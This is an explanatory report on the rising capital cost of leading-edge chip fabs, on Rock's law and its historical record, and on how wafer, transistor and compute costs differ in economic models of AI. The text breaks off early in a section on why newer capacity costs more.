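# The rising capital cost of leading-edge chip capacity, and what it means for the marginal cost of compute in economic models of AI

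## Fabs, wafers and the different meanings of cost

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A new fab for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and according to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, that cost doubles about every four years. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips from these fabs, so economists who model the effects of AI have to estimate the price of additional computing power. To get that price from the cost of a fab, they have to work out the cost per wafer, then per chip, and then per calculation. Cost can rise by one of these measures while falling by another.

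### From wafer to accelerator

*How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides chip making into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers produce files that describe the chip's layout, and specialized machines use these files to make photomasks, which work like stencils. Fabrication starts with a bare wafer, 300 mm across at advanced fabs. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and cover the film with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask, which leaves a pattern of gaps in the coating, and other machines etch away the film under the gaps. The fab also implants foreign atoms to change how the silicon conducts electricity, and polishes off excess material. The cycle repeats until the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, are complete, and then repeats to build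 the metal wiring above them. IAPS counts hundreds of steps, while Tom's Hardware, in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, gives about 5,000, presumably by counting more finely.

A fab processes each wafer as a whole, forming trillions of transistors on it together. Much of the work, and therefore much of the cost, is per wafer, whatever the pattern on it. Fitting more transistors on the same wafer lowers that cost per transistor.

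A finished wafer usually goes to another plant, which cuts it into rectangular chips called dies and tests them. Many fail. *Methodology*, the documentation for a chip components dataset from the AI research institute Epoch AI, gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. The packaging plant then mounts the good logic dies, which do the calculating, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For most AI chips, it uses a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The finished package is an accelerator. When packaging fails, the plant loses both the logic dies and the memory.

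The number of accelerators from a wafer is the number of dies on it, times the share that work, times the share that survive packaging, divided by the number of dies in each accelerator. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, the die yield is 70 percent and the packaging yield is 95 percent, it gives 42 good dies. These make about 40 accelerators with one die each, or about 20 with two dies each.

### Nodes and wafer capacity

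A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2. The number in the name used to be the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the flow of current. IEEE Spectrum dates the start of the mismatch between the two to around 2000, when physical limits kept companies from simply shrinking the transistor. Companies eventually named each node by taking 70 percent of the previous node's number, according to an industry roadmap that the trade site EDACafe (2020) quotes. A pattern that shrinks to 70 percent of its length in both directions takes up about half the area, so the names suggest that each node fits twice as many transistors in the same space. The actual gain can be much smaller, and nobody can work it out from the name. The leading edge is the newest node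 or two in volume production, which at the end of 2026 means N3 and N2.

The industry counts capacity in wafers started per month. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC's N2 capacity will reach about 90,000 a month by the end of 2026, compared with roughly 40,000 for Intel's most advanced fab when it is fully running. Older nodes account for most of the volume. TSMC reports a total capacity of more than 17 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers in 2025, and 90,000 a month is about 1.1 million a year, or about 6 percent of that total.

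Fabs have no standard size, so "the cost of a fab" is ambiguous. TSMC says its six largest sites have a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year, an average of about 180,000 a month per site. Each of these sites has several phases. Fab 18, for example, has four for N5 and four for N3. A newspaper's figure for the cost of a "fab" may cover one phase or the whole site. Dividing the spending by the capacity it buys removes this ambiguity.

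### Five costs

The capital cost per unit of capacity is the investment needed to add 1,000 wafers a month at a given node. Like the cost of the fab, it is paid once by the owner. The cost of a wafer is a production cost that covers materials, power, labor, upkeep and the wafer's share of the capital charge, which is the yearly cost of owning the equipment and buildings. Dividing the cost of a wafer by the number of transistors on it gives the cost per transistor, and dividing it by the computing power of its chips gives the cost per unit of compute.

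An invented example shows how far the five costs can diverge. An older fab costs $12 billion and makes 20,000 wafers a month. Its successor, one node later, costs $24 billion and makes 30,000. In both fabs, the annual capital charge is 20 percent of the fab's cost, and all other costs are $5,000 per wafer. The older wafer holds 10 trillion transistors and yields 40 accelerators, each counting as one unit of compute. The newer wafer holds 12 trillion transistors and yields 80 units. The extra transistors explain only part of this gain, and the rest comes from faster switching and better chip design.

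| Cost | Older fab | Newer fab | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per fab | $12 billion | $24 billion | +100% |
| Per unit of capacity (1,000 wafers a month) | $600 million | $800 million | +33% |
| Per wafer | $15,000 | $18,333 | +22% |
| Per billion transistors | $1.50 | $1.53 | +2% |
| Per unit of compute (logic only) | $375 | $229 | −39% |

The price of the fab doubles in the example, but the newer fab also makes more wafers, so the capital cost per wafer rises by much less. Running costs stay the same, which makes the percentage increase in the total cost per wafer smaller still. The newer wafer does enough extra computing to outweigh that increase, so the cost per unit of compute falls. That result depends on the numbers chosen, and if the newer wafer did only 20 percent more computing, the cost per unit of compute would rise slightly, as the cost per transistor does.

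The last row covers only the logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that in the fourth quarter of 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips spent about 13 percent of their component budgets on logic, 63 percent on memory and 15 percent on packaging. At those shares, a 22 percent rise in the cost of a wafer adds about 3 percent to the component cost of an accelerator that uses the same amount of wafer. Likewise, if memory, packaging and the rest cost as much per unit of compute as before, the 39 percent saving on logic lowers the component cost of a unit of compute by only about 5 percent.

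The costs in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database are the prices final customers pay, so they include the profits of the chip designer and its suppliers. They exclude the servers, networks and buildings that an accelerator needs to operate.

### Marginal and average cost

Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units, and marginal cost is the extra cost of making one more. Running full, the two invented fabs make 600,000 wafers a year for $10.2 billion, an average of $17,000 each. If the older fab lost some orders and had idle machines, one more wafer would cost only the $5,000 of running costs, because the owner bears the capital charge either way. When both fabs are full, one more wafer requires new capacity, and its long-run cost is $18,333, the figure for the newer fab.

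So the marginal wafer costs more than the average wafer, but the marginal unit of compute costs less than the average unit. The two fabs together supply compute at an average of $266 per unit, and another fab of the newer type would add units at $229 each. Knowing that the marginal cost of wafers is rising is therefore not enough to determine whether the marginal cost of compute is rising.

In practice, chip makers can expand leading-edge capacity even when they have no idle machines and don't build a new fab. TSMC is converting some N5 lines to N3, and Tom's Hardware reports that N3 reuses 85 to 90 percent of the N5 tools, so this capacity costs much less than a new fab. The conversion does use up N5 capacity that other customers might want. AI companies can also outbid phone makers for existing N3 wafers. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in The Decoder, reallocating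 a quarter of the N3 wafers now meant for smartphones would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. The cost to society of each reallocated wafer is the value of the phone chips it would have become.

Marginal cost also depends on which input is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. An additional logic wafer would have produced few additional accelerators that year without more memory and packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory was the tightest afterwards. Logic supply has tightened since. The SemiAnalysis figures put AI's share of N3 output at just under 60 percent in 2026 and a projected 86 percent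 in 2027. These shares cover only N3, while the 12 percent also covers N5, so comparing them overstates the change, but the cost of fab capacity still matters more than it did in 2025.

A company can buy a few more accelerators at roughly the going price, but the whole world would have to pay more per accelerator to triple its purchases, because suppliers would have to rush construction and compete for scarce tools. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, includes this difference in its cost of compute. Economists call the extra expense of expanding a stock quickly an adjustment cost.

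### New chips and installed chips

Wafer capacity limits a flow, the number of new chips made each year. The compute stock is the total computing power of the chips already installed. It is measured in operations per second, but "per second" refers to how fast the chips work, not how fast factories make them.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI also assumes a delay before the sale, with each accelerator shipping ten weeks after its logic wafer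 is completed.

The stock tripled in 2025, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million arrived that year. If the industry kept adding 13 million a year, with no growth in output, the stock would still grow by about two-thirds in the following year and 40 percent the year after, ignoring retirements. If fab capacity stopped growing, the compute stock would therefore keep growing for a long time, but more and more slowly.

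A more expensive fab raises the cost of future chips but does not change what was already spent on installed ones. When an industry's stock grows slowly, as in housing, a change in building costs takes decades to be fully reflected in the average cost of the stock. Two-thirds of the stock of AI chips was less than a year old at the end of 2025, so its average cost closely follows the cost of new chips.

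### Why growth models need the marginal cost

A model that links AI investment to growth has to convert dollars into computing power. The investment decision depends on the marginal cost, because adding compute is worthwhile as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a model of AI and employment, show how the price of compute affects automation. Compute in their model has a rising supply curve, and its price equals the marginal cost of the resources that go into it. A firm gives a task to AI when the compute and the human review together cost less than an hour of human work. This means the task must need fewer than *k\** = γ(1 − *v*)*w*/*p* units of compute, where *w* is the hourly wage, *v* the hours of review, γ the efficiency of the AI and *p* the price of compute. An economist who mistook the doubled price of the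 invented fab for a doubled price of compute would therefore halve this limit. If the price of compute in fact followed the cost of logic down by 39 percent, the limit would rise by 64 percent, to more than three times the mistaken figure. How many tasks fall between the two limits depends on how much compute different tasks need. If the model also reinvests part of the economy's output in chips, the mistake compounds, because too little automation in one year leaves too little income to buy compute in the next. A marginal cost that is too low has the opposite effect. If the model applies the constant price that a single buyer pays to the whole world, its simulated economy can accumulate chips faster than fabs could make them, and automation arrives too early.

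## Rock's law and the record of fab costs

Rock's law is named after Arthur Rock, the investor who helped set up the chip maker Intel in 1968. It is also known as Moore's second law, after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. Versions of the law differ on what doubles and how fast.

### Origin and wording

The earliest version with a traceable history comes from VLSI Research, a market research firm that tracked the chip equipment industry. Its head, Hutcheson (2006), writes in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* that the firm published a chart in the 1980s showing the cost of a fab doubling every two nodes. By this account, Hartwig Ruell of Siemens named the trend "Hutcheson's Law" in 1989, Ken Thompson of Intel called it "Rock's Law" in 1994, and Business Week called it "Moore's 2nd Law" in 1996. Hutcheson has an obvious interest in this chronology, but others can check its names and dates.

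Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that a new generation of technology used to arrive about every three years, until chip makers trying to get ahead of each other moved to every two. Doubling every two nodes therefore meant doubling about every six years at the old pace and every four at the new one.

The versions also differ on which cost doubles. Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, a survey of engineers' rules of thumb, applies the four-year doubling to "semiconductor tools", the machines inside a fab. A fab's cost also depends on how many machines it holds, so it can grow at a different rate from the cost of each tool. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a research group, describes Rock's law as an exponential rise in the cost of making chips. Taken literally, this conflicts with Hutcheson's reading of Moore's law, in which the cost of making a chip of the best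 size for its time stays roughly constant.

According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, Moore stated the second law at about the same time as the first, in 1965, and credited it to Rock, an Intel board member. But Intel was not founded until 1968, and Moore's 1965 article predicted the number of components on a chip. In the 1990s, Moore remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that people used "Moore's Law" for almost any industry trend that makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In his 2006 chapter, he described equipment prices rising exponentially and capital costs growing faster than revenue, but he gave no doubling time and did not claim a second law.

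Rock's own words are harder to establish. According to *the price of independence*, an article from the British engineering institution IET, Rock found in the late 1990s that the cost of fitting out a fab had risen to $12 million, from $12,000 in the late 1960s. Both figures are too low for a whole leading-edge fab, since VLSI Research put the average fab at $3 million in 1966 and $1.4 billion in 1997. A thousandfold rise in thirty years also means that costs doubled every three years, rather than every four as in Rock's law. The figures would fit a single machine much better, since the best lithography tools cost on the order of $10 million by 2002. If they do describe a machine, Rock was talking about tools, as in Ross's wording, and later writers extended the remark to whole fabs.

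### The record from 1966 to 2026

Published fab costs mix estimates, budgets and money spent, and these can differ widely even for one site. Gwennap (1993), in *Estimating IC Manufacturing Costs*, reported that Intel expected to spend $800 million on a new fab in Arizona before its first production chips in 1996. In 1997 Moore told Scientific American that an Intel fab near Phoenix, very probably the same one, would cost more than $2.5 billion at full capacity, whereas the earlier figure covered only what was needed to start production. The interview, published as *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs), also gives Intel's total investment in an Albuquerque fab as $2.7 billion.

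Several later figures are company announcements. Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, a teaching page, collects some from the trade press. The page also shows that round numbers can mislead. It puts the cost of a generation of memory chips around 1990, including the factory, at $2 million, but VLSI Research put the average cost of a fab at $650 million in 1991. Hutcheson (2010), in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?*, gives the cost and capacity of a Toshiba memory fab. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, repeats a figure of $14 billion as the price of a fab in 2015. That figure comes from Samsung's announcement of a plant for memory and processors, due to start production in 2017. The $28 billion for a 2 nm fab is an industry estimate that assumes about 50,000 wafers a month.

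All costs in the table are in dollars of the day.

| Year | Fab | Cost | Wafers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Average fab | $3 million | 4,000 (51 mm) | Estimate, Hutcheson |
| 1977 | Average fab | $9 million | 11,000 (102 mm) | Estimate, Hutcheson |
| 1985 | Average fab | $100 million | 22,000 (125 mm) | Estimate, Hutcheson |
| 1993 | Typical fab, one node behind | $200–300 million | About 22,000 (150 mm) | Estimate, Gwennap |
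| 1993 | Average fab | $925 million | 20,000 (200 mm) | Estimate, Hutcheson |
| 1996 | Intel, Arizona, to first output | $800 million | Not given | Plan from 1993, Gwennap |
| 1997 | Intel, Albuquerque | $2.7 billion | Not given | Total investment, Gibbs |
| 1997 | Average fab | $1.4 billion | 20,000 (200 mm) | Estimate, Hutcheson |
| 2002 | Intel Fab 11X expansion | $2 billion | Not given (300 mm) | Announcement at opening, Kiel University |
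| 2002 | Average fab | $680 million | 20,000 (200 mm) | Estimate, Hutcheson |
| 2005 | Average fab | $2.7 billion | 40,000 (300 mm) | Forecast, Hutcheson |
| 2005 | Intel Fab 32 | $3 billion | Not given (300 mm) | Announcement, output due 2007, Kiel University |
| 2010 | Toshiba, flash memory | $8.5 billion | 240,000 | Reported cost, Hutcheson |
| 2015 | Samsung, memory and processors | $14 billion | Not given | Announcement, EPFL |
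| 2025 | 2 nm fab | $28 billion | 50,000 (300 mm) | Industry estimate |
| 2026 | Leading-edge fab | $10–20 billion | Not given | Estimate, International Center for Law & Economics |

Only the Albuquerque figure is clearly money that a company had spent on a working fab. VLSI Research's averages are lower than leading-edge costs, by about half in 1997. Hutcheson's *Design Costs too high?* gives a little support for the 1970s, recalling the industry's complaints as the cost of a fab neared $10 million, but this is the same author's memory and not an independent source.

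### Testing the doubling time

A cost that doubles every four years grows by 19 percent a year. The doubling time between two dates is the number of years separating them, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the cost ratio. The last column of the next table adjusts for inflation using the US consumer price index, which roughly doubled between 1996 and 2025.

| From | To | Doubling time, nominal | Doubling time, real |
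|---|---|---|---|
| 1966, average fab | 2005, average fab (forecast) | 4.0 years | 5.4 years |
| 1977, average fab | 1994, average fab ($1.2 billion) | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1996, Intel Arizona, to first output | 2015, Samsung | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 1996, Intel Arizona, to first output | 2025, 2 nm estimate | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |
| 1997, Intel Albuquerque | 2025, 2 nm estimate | 8.3 years | 11.8 years |
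| 2005, Intel Fab 32 | 2025, 2 nm estimate | 6.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 1966, average fab | 2025, 2 nm estimate | 4.5 years | 6.0 years |

The first row matches the law almost exactly, but costs did not rise steadily between those dates. VLSI Research's average only tripled in the eleven years to 1977. It then doubled every 2.4 years until 1994, peaked in 1997 and fell by half by 2002. Hutcheson writes that the firm had predicted the plateau in the early 1990s, and finds it ironic that the law became famous just as the trend was ending. Costs rose again when the industry moved to 300 mm wafers.

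The choice of starting point matters just as much for the recent period. Starting from the $800 million for Arizona gives a doubling time of 5.7 years, but this compares a fab that had only just begun production with one at full capacity. Albuquerque is a fairer match for the 2 nm estimate and gives a doubling time of more than eight years. The nominal cost of a leading-edge fab has probably doubled every six to eight years since the late 1990s, or risen 9 to 12 percent a year. Under Rock's law, with costs doubling every four years, a fab that cost $3 million in 1966 would cost $98 billion in 2026, three and a half times the highest figure in the record.

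### Fab size and the cost of capacity

The cost of a fab, *F*, equals its size in wafers a month, *S*, times the capital cost per unit of capacity, *k*. Growth rates therefore add up:

growth in *F* = growth in *S* + growth in *k*

The growth rates of fab size and of capital cost per unit of capacity add up to the growth rate of fab cost, exactly for continuously compounded rates and approximately for ordinary ones. Between 1985 and 1997, for example, VLSI Research's estimate of the average fab cost grew by 21.8 percent a year, with size contributing −0.8 percentage points and capital cost per unit of capacity contributing 22.6. Wafers also grew, so dividing again by wafer area gives the capital cost per square centimeter of capacity. The next table shows the total change over each period, so its columns multiply rather than add.

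| Period | Cost of a fab | Wafers a month | Cost per unit of capacity | Area of a wafer | Cost per cm² of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1985 | ×33 | ×5.5 | ×6.1 | ×6.0 | ×1.0 |
| 1985–1997 | ×14 | ×0.9 | ×15 | ×2.6 | ×5.9 |
| 1997–2005 (forecast) | ×1.9 | ×2.0 | ×0.97 | ×2.3 | ×0.43 |
| 2005–2025 | ×10 | ×1.25 | ×8.4 | ×1.0 | ×8.4 |

Until 1985, fabs became more expensive because they processed more and larger wafers. A square centimeter of capacity cost the same at the end of the period as at the beginning, even without adjusting for inflation. From 1985 to 1997, size contributed nothing, and almost all of the increase came from more expensive capacity. In the forecast for 2005, a fab costs twice as much only because it makes twice as many wafers. The last row exaggerates the increase because it compares an average fab with a leading-edge one, but the gap is too wide for that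 to explain most of it.

Hutcheson made a similar calculation in 2010, after a speaker at a chip conference predicted $100 billion fabs. Toshiba's $8.5 billion fab could process 240,000 wafers a month, equivalent to $3.5 billion for a standard memory fab processing 100,000 a month. That was about what companies had paid for one over the previous ten years. Hutcheson argued that fab costs, measured by depreciation per wafer, had been flat for twenty years, and that a fab would cost $100 billion only if someone chose to build one that big.

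VLSI Research's own data support the claim, with a qualification. The average fab of 1991 cost $33 million for each 1,000 wafers a month of capacity, and Toshiba's cost $35 million. Between the two, the figure rose to $69 million in 1997 and then fell. The steep part of that rise is consistent with Gwennap's 1993 estimate that each new generation raised the cost of processing a wafer by about 60 percent, mainly because of equipment and process development. Toshiba's fab also made memory, so its cost is weak evidence of what leading-edge logic capacity costs.

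The flat trend has ended for logic. The 2 nm estimate is $560 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, more than eight times the 2005 forecast. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* describes one cause. When a pattern is too fine for one exposure, the fab has to print the layer in two, so it must either halve the number of wafers going through that stage or buy twice as many lithography machines, which are already the largest item in its equipment budget.

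### The "fact or fiction" argument

VLSI Research's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003), now on the site of a successor company, TechInsights, argues against treating Rock's law as a warning. It examines whether expensive fabs will end Moore's law. It charts the average cost of a fab, then depreciation (the part of the purchase price that the owner writes off each year) per wafer, per square centimeter and per transistor.

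Hutcheson's 2006 slides include enough data on cost, capacity and density to work out all three. The table below assumes that each fab runs at full capacity and that its owner writes it off evenly over five years. The last column uses the transistor density of a leading chip of the time and ignores defective chips.

| Year | Depreciation per wafer | Per cm² | Per million transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
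| 1966 | $12.50 | $0.61 | $1,762 |
| 1977 | $14 | $0.17 | $6.07 |
| 1985 | $76 | $0.62 | $2.22 |
| 1993 | $771 | $2.45 | $2.19 |
| 1997 | $1,146 | $3.65 | $0.80 |
| 2002 | $567 | $1.80 | $0.06 |

Between 1966 and 2002, depreciation rose 45-fold per wafer and tripled per square centimeter, while the number of transistors per square centimeter grew about 90,000-fold. Depreciation per transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 30,000, in line with Hutcheson's "4 orders-of-magnitude". The paper's core argument is that chip makers pay more for a fab because it makes so many more transistors, so the cost per transistor can collapse even as the price of the building and machines rises.

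The table also shows that depreciation per transistor hardly changed between 1985 and 1993, which the paper's conclusion does not mention. Density quadrupled over that period, but so did the cost of capacity per square centimeter. Hutcheson's own series for depreciation per transistor has the same pause, with 1993 slightly above 1985. (Its levels are hard to accept, since they put depreciation in 2002 at more than eight times the average selling price of a transistor in the same slides.) The long decline therefore depended on density growing faster than the cost of capacity, which it did not do for most of a decade. The argument also covers only capital, and only up to 2002, so it does not show whether transistors still get cheaper at today's nodes.

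### Larger wafers

Wafer size accounts for much of the difference between the columns for wafers and square centimeters. Moore's team made its first planar transistors in 1959 on wafers three-quarters of an inch across, and Moore argued then that the crystal was so poor that yields on anything larger would drop to zero. A 300 mm wafer has about 250 times the area. Much of the cost of fabrication is per wafer, so a larger wafer spreads that cost over more chips. Larger wafers reduce the lithography cost per chip much less, because the machine exposes the wafer one patch at a time and takes longer on a larger wafer.

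The move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which began around 2000, increased wafer area by a factor of 2.25. New Electronics says this effectively doubled the number of chips per wafer, and recommends larger wafers as a way to keep costs down. When Intel opened its Fab 11X expansion in 2002, it said that 300 mm wafers and a new node together would cut manufacturing costs, and that the plant would use about 40 percent less energy and 42 percent less purified water than a 200 mm facility. But trade headlines that Kiel University collected in October 2003 put leading-edge fabs at $4 billion, cited an analyst who thought blank 300 mm wafers were still too expensive, and reported that refitted 200 mm fabs had a significant cost advantage for some products.

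VLSI Research's figures can support either side, depending on which year's 200 mm fab is used for comparison. The firm forecast that a 300 mm fab in 2003 would cost $2.5 billion for 40,000 wafers a month, or about $1.48 of depreciation per square centimeter on the same five-year basis. That is 59 percent less than for the average 200 mm fab in 1997, but only 18 percent less than in 2002, after the price of 200 mm fabs had halved. The 2002 comparison is closer to the choice a company faced at the time, and it suggests a modest saving on capital. It leaves out labor and materials, where a larger wafer may have saved more.

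Chip makers never adopted the 450 mm wafers that Moore expected to come next, which would have increased wafer area another 2.25-fold. Between 1966 and 1985, larger wafers had offset the whole increase in capital cost per wafer. Wafers have not grown since the move to 300 mm, so only denser or faster chips can offset the increase since then.

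## Capital cost per unit of capacity, node by node

The estimate of $560 million for 1,000 wafers a month at 2 nm comes from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm. Other analysts have published figures for earlier nodes, using different units and definitions of capital. For N5, the highest figure is about 60 percent above the lowest.

### The estimates in one unit

The press has often quoted a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote the technical report behind CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* in April 2020, and TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reproduces their figures for four TSMC nodes. The series gives the investment per wafer of annual capacity, which is $16,746 at 5 nm. One unit of capacity, 1,000 wafers a month, is 12,000 wafers a year, so it costs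 $16,746 × 12,000, or about $201 million.

The other estimates are derived from the cost of a whole fab. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), which summarizes a cost model from the research firm Creative Strategies, puts a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month at about $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for N2 and its variant A16. For roughly the same capacity, IBS estimates about $20 billion at 3 nm and $28 billion at 2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Dividing these figures by 50 gives the cost per 1,000 wafers a month. TSMC has also published the size and cost of Fab 18, its main N5 site. It planned to spend about $17 billion on the first three phases, for just over 80,000 wafers a month, according to SemiAnalysis's *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022).

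| Source | Node | Original figure | $ million per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 16/12 nm (2015) | $11,220 per yearly wafer | 135 |
| CSET | 10 nm (2017) | $13,169 per yearly wafer | 158 |
| CSET | 7 nm (2018) | $14,267 per yearly wafer | 171 |
| CSET | 5 nm (2020) | $16,746 per yearly wafer | 201 |
| TSMC plan, in Patel and Ahmad | N5 | $17 billion for 80,000 a month | 213 |
| Bajarin | N5 | $16 billion for 50,000 a month | 320 |
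| IBS, in Tom's Hardware | 3 nm | $20 billion for 50,000 a month | 400 |
| IBS, in Tom's Hardware | 2 nm | $28 billion for 50,000 a month | 560 |
| Bajarin | N2 and A16 | $28–30 billion for 50,000 a month | 560–600 |

The CSET figures rise at a constant 8.3 percent a year, with increases of 17.4 percent from 2015 to 2017, 8.3 percent from 2017 to 2018 and 17.4 percent from 2018 to 2020. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, explains why. CSET took 23 phases at four TSMC sites, divided the initial investment in each by its yearly capacity, and fitted an exponential curve to the results over time. It then took each node's figure from the curve at the date the node entered production. Any node that TSMC introduced in 2018 would have been given the same figure, however hard it was to make. The series is therefore evidence of a trend over time, but it can't show how much more one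 node costs than the last.

Scotten Jones runs IC Knowledge, a company that sells cost models to chip makers and their suppliers, so he was criticizing a free competitor, but his objections are specific. TSMC announces the investment and capacity of only some fabs, and its announcements are often closer to aspirations than to what it ends up spending. It may build a clean room first and install the machines over several years, and later investments often raise the final capacity. TSMC also sometimes expands two nodes in the same year, so the cost of capacity in a given year doesn't belong to one node. CSET also left out a smaller TSMC site in China, though Jones considers this less important. His remaining objections are to the depreciation and markup that CSET added to get from capital to a wafer price.

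### Building the figure from the tools up

Jones starts from the manufacturing process. For each node, his company writes out a representative sequence of steps, drawing on conference papers, patents and the dissection of finished chips. It keeps a database of the price, speed and floor space of each kind of machine, and another of every 300 mm fab in the world, with up to twelve upgrades or expansions for each. From these it calculates which machines a fab needs and what they cost. The method amounts to a sum over all the types of machine in the fab:

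*k* = 1,000 × Σ (*n* × *p* / *q*) + *B*

Here *k* is the capital cost of the capacity to make 1,000 wafers a month, *n* is the number of times each wafer passes through a type of machine, *p* is the price of one machine, *q* is the number of passes it can complete in a month, and *B* is the cost of the buildings and clean rooms.

At N5, the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows smaller features than older machines can print. TechSpot reports that an EUV scanner cost about $120 million in 2020 and that an N5 wafer has up to 14 EUV layers. If a scanner averages 100 wafers an hour around the clock, or 73,000 a month, and each layer takes one pass, then processing 1,000 wafers a month takes 14,000 passes. That is 19 percent of one scanner's time, or $23 million of capital. EUV scanners would therefore account for only about a tenth of CSET's figure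 for the node, and a smaller share of Bajarin's.

To check the method, Jones added up his calculated spending for all of TSMC's 300 mm fabs and compared it with the capital spending the company had reported since 2000. He found an excellent match, and equally good ones for Samsung, Intel, Micron and others. Badly wrong tool prices would have thrown off these totals. The check is weaker for any single node, because an overestimate for one node can cancel an underestimate for another. Jones's estimates are similar to CSET's capital series at 90 nm but move steadily further from it as the nodes get smaller. He doesn't say whether his are higher or lower, and his company sells the figures.

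IBS and Bajarin disclose less about their methods. Bajarin describes a proprietary model that combines many sources, but only subscribers can see the details. The low end of his N2 range matches the IBS figure and assumes the same fab size, so the two estimates may not be independent. Tom's Hardware checked a different IBS estimate, $50 for a 3 nm Apple phone processor, and got about $40 using the likely chip size and a realistic yield. That difference is a reason not to rely on the second digit of the IBS fab estimate, though it doesn't discredit the estimate.

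The estimates disagree much more about the level of cost than about its growth. CSET's curve, in 2020 dollars, would reach $300 million if extended to 2025, or about $370 million after adjusting for inflation. Bajarin's figure for N2 is 1.5 to 1.6 times that, and his figure for N5 is 1.6 times CSET's (assuming he gives it in the dollars of the time). The similar ratios suggest that the two sources count different things. CSET's figures cover only the initial investment, while Bajarin's may include machines that a fab adds before it reaches full output. Either source gives capital cost growth of roughly 12 or 13 percent a year in current dollars from 2020 to 2025.

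### TSMC's statement and its yearly spending

TSMC has made one direct statement about capital cost per unit of capacity. In January, on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer said that 1,000 wafers a month of capacity takes substantially more capital at N2 than at N3. The company added to the transcript that A14, the node due in 2028, will cost even more. It cited more expensive tools and a more complex process. The officer was explaining to investors why TSMC needs high margins, and gave no number. But the company knows its own costs, and the statement is consistent with the 40 percent increase from 3 nm to 2 nm in the IBS estimates.

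Dividing TSMC's yearly spending by the capacity it adds gives only a rough estimate of the missing number. According to the Korean news report *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), N3 capacity will grow from 120,000 or 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026, while N2 reaches 90,000. N2 only entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, so the two nodes together add at most about 145,000 wafers a month during 2026. TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion that year, with 70 to 80 percent going to advanced nodes, or about $46.5 billion at the midpoints. That is $321 million per 1,000 wafers a month of added capacity.

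Other assumptions are just as defensible and give very different estimates. If the N3 capacity came mostly from N5 lines converted at little cost, all the spending should be assigned to N2, and the estimate is $517 million. If TSMC paid in 2024 for the capacity that opens in 2026, the relevant total is the $29.8 billion it spent that year. With the same share for advanced nodes, the estimate then falls to $154 million, which is less than CSET's figure for 7 nm.

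Dividing a year's capital spending by the capacity added that year misstates the cost per unit, mainly because the spending comes years before the output. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC's budget roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, so with a two-year delay this calculation would give about twice the true cost for 2026, even if the cost of capacity had not changed. Converted lines and faster production lower the result, because they add wafers without much new equipment. The budget also pays for machines and buildings at nodes that aren't in production yet.

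Spending over several years gives a more useful rough ceiling on the cost. TSMC spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, of which about $76 billion went to advanced nodes if the share was the same as in 2026. At the IBS price, N2 capacity of 90,000 wafers a month would take $50 billion of the advanced-node spending. The remaining $26 billion would have to cover the growth of N3, the Arizona fabs and early work on later nodes. This is possible but tight, so the IBS price may be somewhat higher than what TSMC pays in Taiwan.

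### Why newer capacity costs more

In the formula for *k*, capacity becomes more expensive when each wafer makes more passes through machines, when the machines cost more, or when each machine handles fewer wafers. All three have happened, and the increase in passes has probably mattered most.

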